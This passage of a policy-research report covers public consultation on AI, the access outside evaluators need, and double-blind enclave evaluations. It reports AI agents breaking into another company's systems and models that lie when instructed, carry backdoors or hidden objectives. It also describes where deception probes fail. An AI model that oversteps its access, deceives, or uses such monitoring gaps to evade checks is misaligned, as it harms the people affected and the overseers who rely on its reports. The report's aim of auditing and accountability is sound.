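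Another problem is that the 89% probably includes many people who had barely thought about the matter. Verasight's results for the disclosure question show four answers, from strong support to strong opposition, and no "not sure". Many people chose such an option when other questions offered it. Asked whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge a model's safety, 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion, and 35% weren't sure when asked who should have the final say in such disputes.

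The disclosure question leaves out trade secrets and the chance that a published result might help an attacker. Somebody who supports "disclosure" might be content with a pass or fail result, or might want every transcript. The polls are good evidence that Americans want outsiders to test powerful models and want to hear the outcome, but very little evidence of who they think should get which details, or when.

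### Asking people to deliberate

A consultation can give people more time and information than a poll. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an attempt to compare public preferences with the Model Spec, the company's rules for how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed between five and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and ranked four possible answers to every prompt. OpenAI selected the prompts and generated the answers. It then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and the model agreed with the participants about 80% of the time. OpenAI acknowledges that part of that agreement may come from the model's earlier training on human preferences. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

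OpenAI's researchers turned these disagreements into proposed changes. After an internal review, the company adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest. It was not obliged to adopt any, and it warned that changes to its highest-ranking rules were less likely to be accepted. It didn't ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. OpenAI admits that its choice of prompts shaped the results, and it published the data for other researchers to use.

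Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* brought together 503 people from the United States and India in November 2025. Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and the AI developer Cohere also took part. The guiding questions were how people should use AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) and where users saw the most value in them. Participants received briefing materials, questioned experts and talked in small groups. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, written by the forum's organisers, reports that academics and civil-society groups had checked the materials for balance.

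The participants were wary of letting agents handle medical or financial tasks, but less so if the user had to approve the final step. They also wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. Meta describes the forum as a way for companies to understand what people expect, and neither Meta nor Stanford reports any promise to act on the results.

Anthropic ran an earlier exercise in 2023, in which about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on rules for the "constitution" that guides its model, Claude. *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) describes others, including one that Google commissioned. The OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic exercises all concerned how a product should behave, not what developers should disclose about their own safety tests, so they offer little help in designing an information flow.

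Universities have run exercises on broader questions. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports on 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland who met in November 2025 and produced 20 proposals, alongside a survey of 734 people. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* covers discussions held a month earlier, in which 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado considered the proposals in Colorado's AI law. The organisers compared participants with control groups, which helps separate the effect of the discussion from the effect of that month's news. But universities can't compel developers to act, so the influence of these exercises depends on whether legislators act on the results.

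### Who controls the agenda

Cohen and Suzor think the company's control over a consultation it runs is a deeper problem than weak follow-up. The company decides who takes part, which subjects they discuss, and which of their recommendations are feasible. In interview studies their paper cites, AI practitioners said commercial labs tended to ask the public for quick advice on narrow points and seldom involved them in deciding what problem to solve. Participants may therefore never discuss the question they care about most, even if they reach a real consensus on every question they receive.

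Consensus can also hide whose interests lost out. A threat that mainly affects a small group may never get the majority's attention, and people who are used to formal discussion have an advantage. Cohen and Suzor conclude that the public needs ways to contest decisions after companies have made them, and they set out three conditions for this.

People have to be able to act as a group. Social media platforms often let an individual appeal a decision, but offer few ways for thousands of people with the same complaint to bring it jointly. Power also has to be divided among bodies that can check each other, and a company shouldn't be able to abolish those bodies when they become inconvenient. Google dismantled an AI ethics board after employees objected to some of its members. At OpenAI in 2023, the non-profit board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he soon returned under pressure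 from investors and staff.

The third condition is access to information that doesn't come from the company. Disclosure can help outsiders scrutinize a company, but it can also influence what they examine. After several platforms set up public archives of political advertisements, their contents influenced what journalists covered during elections. Cohen and Suzor propose publishing auditors' reports, with redactions allowed only on limited grounds. They would also let outsiders challenge companies' trade secret claims, and would use random audits to check how companies handle requests for information.

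One example of successful contestation is Australia's "robodebt" scheme, an automated system for claiming debts from people on welfare. It took complaints, a social media campaign, press coverage that began with a whistleblower, class actions and several official inquiries to expose the scheme's errors and illegality. It isn't clear that any one of these would have been enough alone.

Legal writers have made a similar case against the constitutions that companies write for their models. An article in Lawfare argues that Anthropic overstates the legitimacy of Claude's constitution and plays down where the power to shape the model lies. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, in the California Law Review, takes the starker example of choosing bombing targets with AI and argues that legislatures, treaties and voters should settle that question, however principled a company's chief executive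 may be. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, is more hopeful about constitutions and suggests a People's AI Constitution Council to meet the democratic demands on them.

### The case for deliberation

Defenders of deliberation can reply that the alternative to a company forum is often no consultation. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* warns that companies may neglect ordinary people's view of AI's ethical problems as they compete and seek profit. Deliberation also suits a subject on which more than half of respondents say they don't know enough to have an opinion, because participants can learn what a safety test involves before they say who should see the results. Cohen and Suzor concede that later theories of deliberation try to clarify disagreement and don't insist on consensus.

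Some supporters of citizens' assemblies limit their claims. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, separates the choice of questions from support for assemblies in general. Others think there is too little time to be choosy. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* describes in-person meetings around the world leading to a global citizens' assembly as the ideal, but proposes an online consultation through the large AI platforms as a faster substitute, because ChatGPT alone passed a billion monthly users in June 2026. This would reach a huge number of people, but it would put the developers in charge of delivering questions about themselves.

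Contestation is also biased, because campaigns favour people with time, money and experience. Cohen and Suzor report that companies pay more attention to groups that represent major sources of revenue. A random sample includes people who would never join a campaign, so deliberation is probably the better way to find out what an informed public would want to know. But it can't make a company listen. Companies could partly fix this by promising in advance to answer every recommendation in public, with reasons, by a fixed date, which would at least give critics something definite to contest.

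### Transparency by role

Even a perfect consultation might produce only a general demand for "transparency". *Transparency as Answerability* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) offers a way to make that demand precise. It defines transparency as a relation between a system and a person with a particular role. The system is transparent to that person to the degree that it can answer the questions they legitimately need answered.

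The paper formally defines a role *R* as having three parts, ⟨*Q*, *S*, *V*⟩. *Q* is the set of questions the role needs answered, *S* is what people in the role know about how the system works, and *V* is what they can see of it in operation, for example in its logs. People in the role can answer a question only if *S* or *V* rules out all but one of its possible answers. The system is fully transparent to the role if *S* or *V* does this for every question in *Q*.

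Brännström and colleagues applied this to a municipality that was considering an AI recruitment tool. They drew up questions for five roles, based on more than ten hours of interviews and a study of internal documents. For instance, a candidate needs to know what would have changed the result, and an appeals assessor needs to know whether the recruiters followed the procedure. The researchers then compared three ways of using the tool. In one, it only filtered out applicants who lacked a mandatory qualification, and recruiters could still answer their main questions. In another, it also ranked the remaining applicants and rejected everyone below a cutoff. Recruiters then couldn't tell whether the rejected candidates met the job's criteria, because no recruiter had assessed them.

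The study also found that the tool sometimes sent candidates' answers to outsourced human scorers without telling its users. A recruiter who knew the AI's scoring method still couldn't be sure that the AI had produced a particular score. Brännström and colleagues prove more generally that an observer can't attribute an outcome to the visible steps if it might have come through a path the observer can't see. The same problem arises in safety testing. When a model refuses to help with a weapon, an evaluator can't conclude that the model itself is safe if an undisclosed filter may have blocked the request.

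After the assessment, the tool's provider had to disclose which candidates humans had scored, and the municipality began to record its informal decisions. The lack of such records was a problem that predated any use of AI. Brännström part-owns the firm that carried out the assessment, so independent trials of the method would be useful.

Contextual integrity describes an information flow, and the role-based approach adds a test of whether the flow is useful to its recipient. Brännström and colleagues say that the framework can't choose the roles or the questions. They derive the questions from rights and duties that people already have. This works well for a recruiter, who is legally required to treat candidates equally, but less well for the public, because what the public is entitled to know about AI developers is disputed. Brännström and colleagues also warn that someone with the right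 information but no authority to act on it can't exercise real oversight.

### From a preference to a specification

Most people in the polls would probably accept "no release before dangerous abilities are tested", but engineers and lawyers can't implement it as it stands because it doesn't name the abilities. One possible list comes from an AI Policy Institute (2026) question that describes existing US government tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks, biological weapons or nuclear attacks.

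The preference would also be met if a developer ran the tests, got an alarming result and released the model anyway. Since 80% of Verasight's respondents would let the government block a risky system, most people presumably want test results to affect whether a model is released. "Release" is also ambiguous. The specification below defines it as the first use by anyone outside the team that built the model, including others in the company. This is one possible version, and a developer or a campaign group would make some of these choices differently.

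| Recipient | Information | Timing | Permitted use | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | The version due for release, with and without its safeguards, and a list of earlier tests for the same dangers | Early enough to finish the tests and repeat doubtful ones | Run the agreed tests and report to the other recipients, but not copy the model | A digital fingerprint that matches the tested version to the released one |
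| Regulator | Full results, test conditions and number of attempts | Before release, with time to object | Allow, delay or block release, but not pass details to rivals | A signed report that comes directly from the evaluator |
| Defenders, such as software security teams | The specific weakness that the model can exploit | As soon as the evaluator confirms it | Repair the weakness, and publish nothing until the repair is ready | An example that the defenders can reproduce |
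| Customers | Pass or fail for the version on sale, and the safeguards on which the result depends | At release and after every significant change | Decide whether to buy the model and how to use it | A certificate that carries the same fingerprint |
| Public | The dangers covered, the evaluator's name, the number of attempts, the result, and a list of what is missing and why | No later than the day of release | Any use, including criticism and legal challenge | The evaluator's own statement that the summary is accurate |

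The fingerprint is a short code computed from the model's file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Rivals have no row because they can read whatever the public reads. Defenders get a separate, confidential row because Ding's model suggests that developers report more when a warning doesn't reach their competitors.

Each row should contain the information its recipient needs to answer their likely questions. To find out whether the developer released a model that had failed, a member of the public needs both the result and the release date. They also need the number of attempts to find out whether the model passed only on its fifth try. If the developer persuaded the others to drop that number from the public row, nobody outside could tell, and the certificate would be much less useful.

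The table doesn't specify what counts as a pass. The patient and the illustrator would set different pass marks, and they couldn't settle the disagreement by testing. A citizens' assembly could usefully discuss whether a model that fails tests on cyberattacks but passes those on biological weapons should go only to approved customers, though it would be a poor judge of how many test runs make a result reliable. The regulator's row also applies only if a law gives the regulator power to block a release.

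Someone must also control changes to the table. If the developer alone decides what counts as a "significant change", it can describe every update as minor and never test the model again. Cohen and Suzor's argument applies to these changes as much as to the original choice of rules. Outside groups would need a right to challenge a redaction or propose a new row, and whoever rejected their request would have to publish the reasons.

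## How much access an evaluator needs

The specification in the last section lets an evaluator test the version due for release, with and without its safeguards, but leaves open how much of the model or the company the evaluator may examine. An evaluator might only type in questions and read the answers, or also study the model's internal calculations and read the company's email. Deeper access lets evaluators establish more but exposes more of the developer's secrets, so evaluators and developers often disagree about how much is necessary.

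### The ladder of access

The most limited form is black-box access, in which the evaluator sends inputs to the model and sees only its outputs. This is enough to prove that a problem exists, for example by getting the model to produce a single set of working instructions for a cyberattack. Ruling out problems is much harder, because nobody can try every input.

What an evaluator can learn depends partly on which version of a model it can query. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that the safeguards on a commercial version can hide the model's capabilities, and that query limits can leave too few results for sound statistics. They therefore define black-box access to include switching off the safety filters, testing a "helpful-only" version that hasn't learned to refuse harmful requests,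 and reading the reasoning that the model writes before it answers. That reasoning can show whether the model refused a task or couldn't do it. But a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to carry out an attack.

Even ordinary queries carry some risk for the developer. Outsiders can use them to work out a model's characteristics, extract some of its training data, or train a cheaper model to imitate it (Goyal, Cen and Ho, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, 2026).

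The next level of access includes output probabilities. A language model writes by giving a probability to every possible next word, or piece of a word, and then picking one. An evaluator who sees only the text has to repeat a prompt many times to learn how often the model misbehaves. If a model refuses a dangerous request 999 times in 1,000, an evaluator who collects 1,000 answers still has a 37% chance of seeing only refusals. The probabilities could reveal the rare answer immediately if it starts differently from a refusal. The probabilities can also reveal the model's size and parts of its design to anyone who wants to copy it.

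Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while processing an input. Evaluators can train a small program, called a probe, to detect particular information in them. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) gives the example of a model that may pander to its users' politics. An evaluator could miss pandering even after reading thousands of answers. If a probe can't detect from the activations whether the user is conservative or liberal, that is stronger evidence that the model won't pander than finding no pandering in its answers, although a better probe might succeed.

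With access to the weights, evaluators can calculate, rather than guess, which changes to an input would push the model towards a failure. They can also retrain the model. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but retraining on a small number of harmful examples can undo nearly all of that training, so this test shows what a thief could get out of a stolen model. Developers fear that evaluators will steal the weights themselves. Casper and colleagues suggest structured access, which would let evaluators run any analysis without being able to copy the weights. The next section describes hardware that could enforce this.

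Dangerous requests aren't always obvious. According to Casper and colleagues, sharing a small subset of the weights is probably safe, but some combinations of weights and activations could let someone reconstruct the parts they hadn't seen. They suggest developers should be able to object to a specific request and have someone adjudicate the dispute.

Training data can show what a model may have learned and where a fault came from. Researchers have found previously overlooked child-abuse material in widely used datasets. An evaluator can also check whether the data included the test questions or copyrighted books. By sharing the data, the developer risks exposing any personal information it contains and revealing selection and filtering methods that rivals could imitate. Charnock and colleagues describe partial disclosures, such as the proportion of the data that covers dangerous subjects.

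Documents and logs let evaluators check a developer's claims and focus on what the developer hasn't tested. Full transcripts of internal tests can show whether a model failed a dangerous task because it lacked the ability or because the testers didn't try very hard. But transcripts can also contain details about pathogens or weaknesses in safeguards, and system logs may contain customers' personal data. A yes-or-no statement is safer, but the evaluator has to take the developer's word for it. OpenAI gave METR such a statement, confirming that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's own results.

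Finally, staff can explain things nobody wrote down, but talking to them also makes it easier for an evaluator to carry secrets between companies. Casper and colleagues reply that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because developers regularly try to recruit each other's researchers. A later section covers evaluators who work inside a developer with access like an employee's.

Evaluators don't have to gain these levels of access in order. In 2026, outside researchers investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices but, as Goyal and colleagues report, could not query the main model involved.

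Evaluators also need enough time. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had only a week, while the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests or rerun ones that failed. But during a longer evaluation, the developer may change the model before release.

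### Is black-box access enough?

Outside audits of leading models had mostly relied on black-box access when Casper and colleagues argued in January 2024 that it couldn't support a rigorous audit. Evaluators with only this access have to guess which inputs matter, so they can miss a backdoor (a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave). They also can't study a safety filter separately from the model behind it. A developer that knows the test questions can correct the answers without fixing the underlying fault. Black-box explanations of a model's decisions are often unreliable, and black-box tests that find a failure give engineers little help in fixing it.

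The next month, a practising algorithm auditor rejected all five criticisms in mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024). The auditor argued that an audit should establish whether a system harms people, and that engineers should find out why. An auditor who was also paid to make repairs would have an incentive to find faults that were easy to repair. Auditors also don't have to guess at inputs, because they can use historical records of how the system treated real people.

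That works well for a system that has already made decisions about thousands of patients or job applicants. It works much less well for a new model that might help someone build a biological weapon, because there are no past cases to examine and the audit is meant to prevent the first one.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, took a position between the two. They argued that an informative audit needs at least black-box access, because such access provides concrete evidence about the actual system, but they left open when an auditor needs more.

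Later experiments had mixed results. In a 2025 "auditing game" that Goyal and colleagues describe, a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. But in another study, probes with internal access were only slightly better than black-box methods at detecting deception.

### Varying access, data and compute together

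Goyal and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote the 2024 middle position, asked whether evaluators could make up for missing access with more data or computing power.

Their method starts with a property that the evaluator wants to measure, such as whether a reply is a lie. The researchers train a probe to detect it and vary how much of the model the probe can see, how much data it gets (counted in queries), and how much compute it uses (counted in parameters). They train and test probes 64 times at every combination of the three to allow for chance, then draw contour lines through the combinations that perform equally well. If a line joins a combination with high access and little data to one with low access and a lot of data, the evaluator can make up for less access with more data. If the line runs parallel to the data axis, extra data doesn't improve the probe's performance.

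| | Fairness | Manipulation | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How differently does the model treat two groups? | Did the developer report the model's real response? | Is the model's reply a lie? |
| Models tested | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B |
| Number of queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | At most 1,400 for each model | Between 100 and 3,000 for each model |
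| Probe size, in parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
| What helped most | Queries and probe size | Access | Access, up to the first internal layer |

The classifiers are simple programs that sort inputs into two classes, and the researchers trained them on synthetic data with only five features. The language models are real ones with 24 to 72 billion parameters.

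**Fairness.** The probe estimated the absolute gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. If a classifier approves 70% of one group and 55% of the other, the gap is 0.15. Larger probes reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, extra queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10. Extra access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is calculated from the model's outputs, so an evaluator who sees enough of them has little need to look inside the model.

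**Manipulation.** In this test, the developer sometimes reported the model's response to a different input, and the probe had to detect the substitution. Goyal and colleagues measured detection by AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen fake response a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

When the probe saw only the classifier's yes-or-no prediction, it scored about 0.50 however much data or compute it had. On average, access to the raw score behind the prediction added 0.08, the internal layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. With full access, the average was still only about 0.69, though this includes probes with a single query per model, which scored close to chance. Using more than about 100 queries helped little.

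**Lies.** The researchers used transcripts in which the language models classified simple statements as true or false, sometimes under instructions to deceive the user. A reply counted as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise classified correctly. The probe was given the question and the reply but not the instruction. The scores below are for the largest probe, averaged over the four models.

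| What the probe could see | 100 transcripts | 1,000 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Text and output probabilities | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| The same, plus one internal layer | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| The same, plus five more layers | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

A probe with access to one internal layer and 100 transcripts did better than one with 3,000 transcripts and no internal access. Access to deeper layers added little, as did more compute. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger raised the score by at most 0.035.

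Results differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. For Mistral, about 1,000 transcripts with output probabilities worked as well as 100 with an internal layer (0.86 and 0.85). For Gemma, it took 3,000 to match the result from 100 with an internal layer (0.93 in both cases). For Qwen, even 3,000 transcripts with output probabilities reached only 0.88, compared with 0.98 for 100 with an internal layer.

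These scores apply only to the kind of lie the probe was trained on. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on other kinds, such as denying knowledge to a user who stated a harmful purpose. On one kind, probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. More training data often made the problem worse, probably because the probes became too specialised. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes may partly have detected traces of the instruction to lie, which wouldn't be present when a model lies on its own initiative. An evaluator worried about unexpected deception therefore can't rely on internal access alone.

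### What a developer can offer instead

If more queries or compute can replace internal access, a developer can protect more of its secrets while the public still learns what it needs. The fairness task is the clearest case. With 100 queries and a large probe, predictions alone gave quite accurate estimates, and seeing inside the classifier hardly improved them. A company that sells a hiring tool could reasonably refuse to share the tool's activations if it offered plenty of queries. A hundred queries would also do little to help a rival imitate the tool.

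However, that trade-off assumes that the answers are genuine. In the manipulation task, where the developer may be dishonest, the study found that no number of queries makes up for seeing only predictions. An evaluator who accepts black-box access to measure fairness therefore needs some other proof that the responses come from the real model.

For detecting lies, the benefit of internal access depends on the model, but a developer may be able to offer something between text and full internal access. Most of the benefit came from a single layer near the output. Goyal and colleagues averaged that layer's activations over the whole reply and compressed them from more than 5,000 numbers to 256 before giving them to the probe. A developer that wouldn't release the raw activations might be willing to release those 256 numbers per reply. The researchers didn't test how much the numbers would reveal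 to a rival, so someone should check that first.

These exchange rates are provisional. A trained probe gives only a lower bound on what an evaluator could achieve, because a better method might get more out of the same resources. For example, a better text-only lie detector could narrow the gap. Two of the three tasks used tiny classifiers, and none tested access to weights or training data, so we can't tell from them whether a thousand extra queries could replace retraining a model to look for dangerous abilities.

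A researcher needs full access to a model, and the right answers, to work out how much access an evaluator can do without. If the model is secret, the researcher may have to trust the developer's own measurements. Researchers could use open models instead, but the gap between Mistral and Qwen suggests that the results might not carry over to secret ones.

Charnock and colleagues propose three standard levels of access. Black-box access with minimal information might suit a minor update, and partial internal access might suit a significant jump in ability. Full internal access might suit a model whose release depends on the results. Standard levels would save a lot of negotiation, but the experiments suggest that access should depend on the evaluator's question as well as the size of the release. Even for a minor update, an evaluator needs more than black-box predictions to check whether the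 developer is reporting real responses.

### Checking claims about the company

Even full access to a model cannot show whether its developer keeps promises. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to judge the whole company from a test of one part. For example, a model might pass every test while the company guards the model's weights poorly.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) divides the evidence about a company's conduct into four types. The table applies them to a hypothetical promise not to release any model without a safety committee's approval, and lists the paper's rating of how confidential each type is.

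| Type | Examples | What it could show about the promise | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes | The committee exists and has the power to block a release | Public to medium |
| Procedural | Process documents, approval emails | The release process requires a vote, and someone recorded one | Low to medium |
| Operational | Staff interviews, message threads, watching the process from start to finish | Members had time to read the test results and felt able to object | Low to high |
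| Technical | System logs, test results | The release came after the vote, and the committee had approved that version | Mostly high |

Structural evidence is easy and fairly safe to share, but it mostly shows what a company intends. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick et al., 2025) gives two examples of practice falling short of intentions. The credit agency Equifax had risk registers and policies for handling incidents before its 2017 data breach, but it failed to fix known weaknesses, which attackers then exploited. Boeing had documented procedures for its 737 MAX aircraft, but audits of its practice found that it systematically failed to follow them.

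Evaluators have already used some of this evidence at AI developers. METR used only documents to review OpenAI's method for testing whether someone could retrain its open model gpt-oss-120b to be dangerous. To review Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, METR used interviews, written answers and a checklist, and judged where the evidence was strong or weak. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, got limited access to the private reasoning of two OpenAI models for a fixed period.

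Operational evidence is probably the hardest to replace, because it shows whether people follow the rules under pressure. But Homewood and colleagues warn that employees who know a reviewer will read their messages may censor themselves or move sensitive conversations elsewhere. A reviewer could also interview employees, but they can be just as guarded in person.

A developer may still refuse to share technical evidence, even under strict controls. Gomez and colleagues say the auditor should then offer only "limited assurance" and explain how the missing evidence affects the conclusions. Outside evaluators could follow the same rule, so readers don't mistake a review of the safety committee's paperwork for proof that the committee approved the model being sold.

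## Testing a model without either side revealing its secrets

An evaluator with secret test questions and a developer with a secret model can't both keep their secrets in an ordinary test. The developer can read any questions the evaluator sends to the developer's service, but the evaluator would need a copy of the model's weights to run the test on its own computers.

Openly released models don't pose this problem, because evaluators can download them. For other models, evaluators have mostly relied on contracts and on developers' promises not to store the test questions ("zero-logging"). *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) argues that these arrangements still depend on trust and that questions can slip into a model's training data by accident. It cites Xu and colleagues (2024), who found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of the 31 models they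 examined, and Schaeffer and colleagues (2026), who found that leaks inflate scores more in larger models. Trask, Messing and colleagues know of no developer that has given an outside evaluator a readable copy of a leading model's weights just to keep a test secret.

In a double-blind evaluation, the model is run on the questions inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that neither side can look into. The enclave protects its contents even from the people who operate the machine.

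### How an enclave works

The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to produce a private key for signing statements. The manufacturer also publishes certificates, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. It destroys that key when the enclave stops. A cloud company employee who removed and examined the memory would find only scrambled data.

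Encryption alone isn't enough, because the software inside the enclave could send the questions to the developer. The evaluator therefore uses remote attestation to check what software is running. As the software loads, each layer computes a fingerprint of the next, and the chip signs a statement listing all the fingerprints. The evaluator compares them with the ones it expects and sends the questions only if they all match.

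The evaluator supplies a random number that the statement must include, so nobody can reuse an old statement. The statement also contains a new public key, and only the enclave holds the matching private key. This stops someone from showing the evaluator a valid statement from one machine and then diverting the questions to another.

A fingerprint is only useful if the evaluator knows which software it belongs to. Ideally, the source code is public, and anyone who builds the program from it gets an identical file with the same fingerprint. A single honest outsider who gets a different result can then expose a substitution. However, outsiders can't rebuild the chip's lowest layers of code, because the manufacturer keeps them secret.

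Cheating is still possible if the cloud company and the chip manufacturer work together. Trask, Messing and colleagues consider the protection strong for anyone who thinks such collusion is unlikely.

### The steps of a double-blind test

The 2026 design uses PySyft, a program from OpenMined that lets organisations run agreed computations on each other's private data. Bluemke and colleagues describe an earlier plan to use it for outside audits of Twitter's and Microsoft's recommendation systems.

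1. The developer and the evaluator agree on what to run and who will receive the results. Each can provide a mock version of its secret, such as a fake model that accepts the same inputs, so that the other side can write code that works with it.
2. One of them rents and starts the enclave. That party can switch it off but has no other special powers.
3. Each side requests a signed statement from the enclave and checks the fingerprints for itself.
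4. If they match, each side opens an encrypted channel into the enclave. The developer sends its weights and code, and the evaluator sends its questions and code. In some other systems, the parties send encrypted files in advance and release the keys at this point.
5. Each side reviews the other's code. The enclave runs nothing until both have approved.
6. The model answers the questions inside the enclave, and the evaluator's code may also score the answers there.
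7. The enclave releases the results to the agreed recipients and shuts down.

The fifth step is awkward because the code may contain trade secrets. Trask, Messing and colleagues rely on the fact that even a secret program consists of ordinary operations. Knowing that a model multiplies two tables of numbers reveals no secrets, although knowing the order of its multiplications might. Each side can therefore redact parts of its code, as long as a checking tool confirms that the hidden parts use only approved operations, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

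This is what each party can see if everything works as designed:

| | Developer | Evaluator | Cloud company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes | No | Encrypted data only |
| Test questions | No | Yes | Encrypted data only |
| Developer's code | Yes | Except redacted parts | Encrypted data only |
| Evaluator's code | Except redacted parts | Yes | Encrypted data only |
| Model's answers | Only if both sides agreed | Only if both sides agreed | Encrypted data only |
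| Final score | Only if both sides agreed | Only if both sides agreed | Encrypted data only |
| Software fingerprints | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### The 2024 rehearsal

Anthropic, the UK AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) and OpenMined tried out an early version in 2024. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe the test in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. It used GPT-2, an old and openly available language model, in place of Anthropic's private models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a set of biology questions, in place of the institute's confidential data.

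Anthropic and the institute each set up a server for their own material. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud with an NVIDIA H100, a chip widely used for AI. A researcher wrote the test using mock data, and both organisations approved the code. Only the researcher who started the test received the results.

Writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent most of the remaining time deciding what to allow. Participants asked for something simpler, like the padlock web browsers show for a secure connection.

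The rehearsal showed that two organisations could complete the procedure. It barely tested whether they would trust it, since neither had anything to lose. The researcher could also see GPT-2's full design, which a developer would want to hide in a real evaluation.

### The Gemini pilots

The 2026 pilots involved real secrets. Google DeepMind provided Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of its lighter commercial models. AVERI, a non-profit institute for AI auditing, tested it on questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The questions covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, the benchmark has 12,000 public practice questions and 12,000 private ones in each language. AVERI used questions from a reserve that no model had ever processed. Its staff decrypted and graded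 the answers.

Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test, using its own private questions to try to get the model to produce content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that neither evaluator could see the weights and that Google DeepMind could see neither the questions nor the answers.

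The AILuminate test ran on a Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor and a single 80-gigabyte H100. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, announced the pilots on 27 August and referred readers to the technical report for the findings. But in that report, Trask, Messing and colleagues don't give scores for either test, the number of questions, the running time or the cost. They say the enclave slows computation by less than 5%, but that figure comes from a 2023 NVIDIA article, not from the pilots.

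So the public learned that the test took place but not how the model performed. The result would have come too late to affect the model's release anyway, since Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2025) is dated 22 July 2025, more than a year before the announcement. That's reasonable for a first trial of the technology, but not for a test meant to inform a release.

The pilots also fell short of the design in three ways, all of which Trask, Messing and colleagues acknowledge.

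- Google's software for running the model included proprietary components, and replacing them with open ones would have taken too much engineering. The evaluators therefore couldn't inspect all the code that handled their questions, and the tool couldn't check it against the approved list. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
- Outsiders couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system and get the same fingerprint, because the build process uses private signing keys. The source code is open, and someone outside the project had validated the process.
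- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation statements.

These weaknesses matter more together than separately. The enclave's main protection is that the cloud company and the chip manufacturer would have to collude to break it. Here the cloud company was Google, which also owned the model, supplied code that nobody else could fully inspect, and vouched for the enclave. An evaluator worried that Google might read the questions still had to trust Google on several points. There's no sign that Google abused that trust, and the arrangement was probably safer than sending the questions to an ordinary Google service. But the 2024 rehearsal was better in one respect, because the cloud belonged to neither Anthropic nor the UK institute.

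### The cost of scaling up

The pilots tested a model that fits on one chip. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes, so the weights alone would need 13 chips like the one in the pilots. The enclave would then have to cover all the chips and the connections between them. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between chips could reveal something about the model's design, even if the messages are encrypted.

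Human labour may cost more than computing. Trask, Messing and colleagues say the main bottleneck is now the legal agreements and the code review. In a related project, ten consultants from the security firm NCC Group (2025) spent 100 person-days reviewing Private AI Compute, a Google system that handles AI requests in a protected part of its cloud. The review still excluded the underlying platform, which relies on AMD chips. Later evaluators could reuse much of such a review if the software stayed the same, but developers change their software often.

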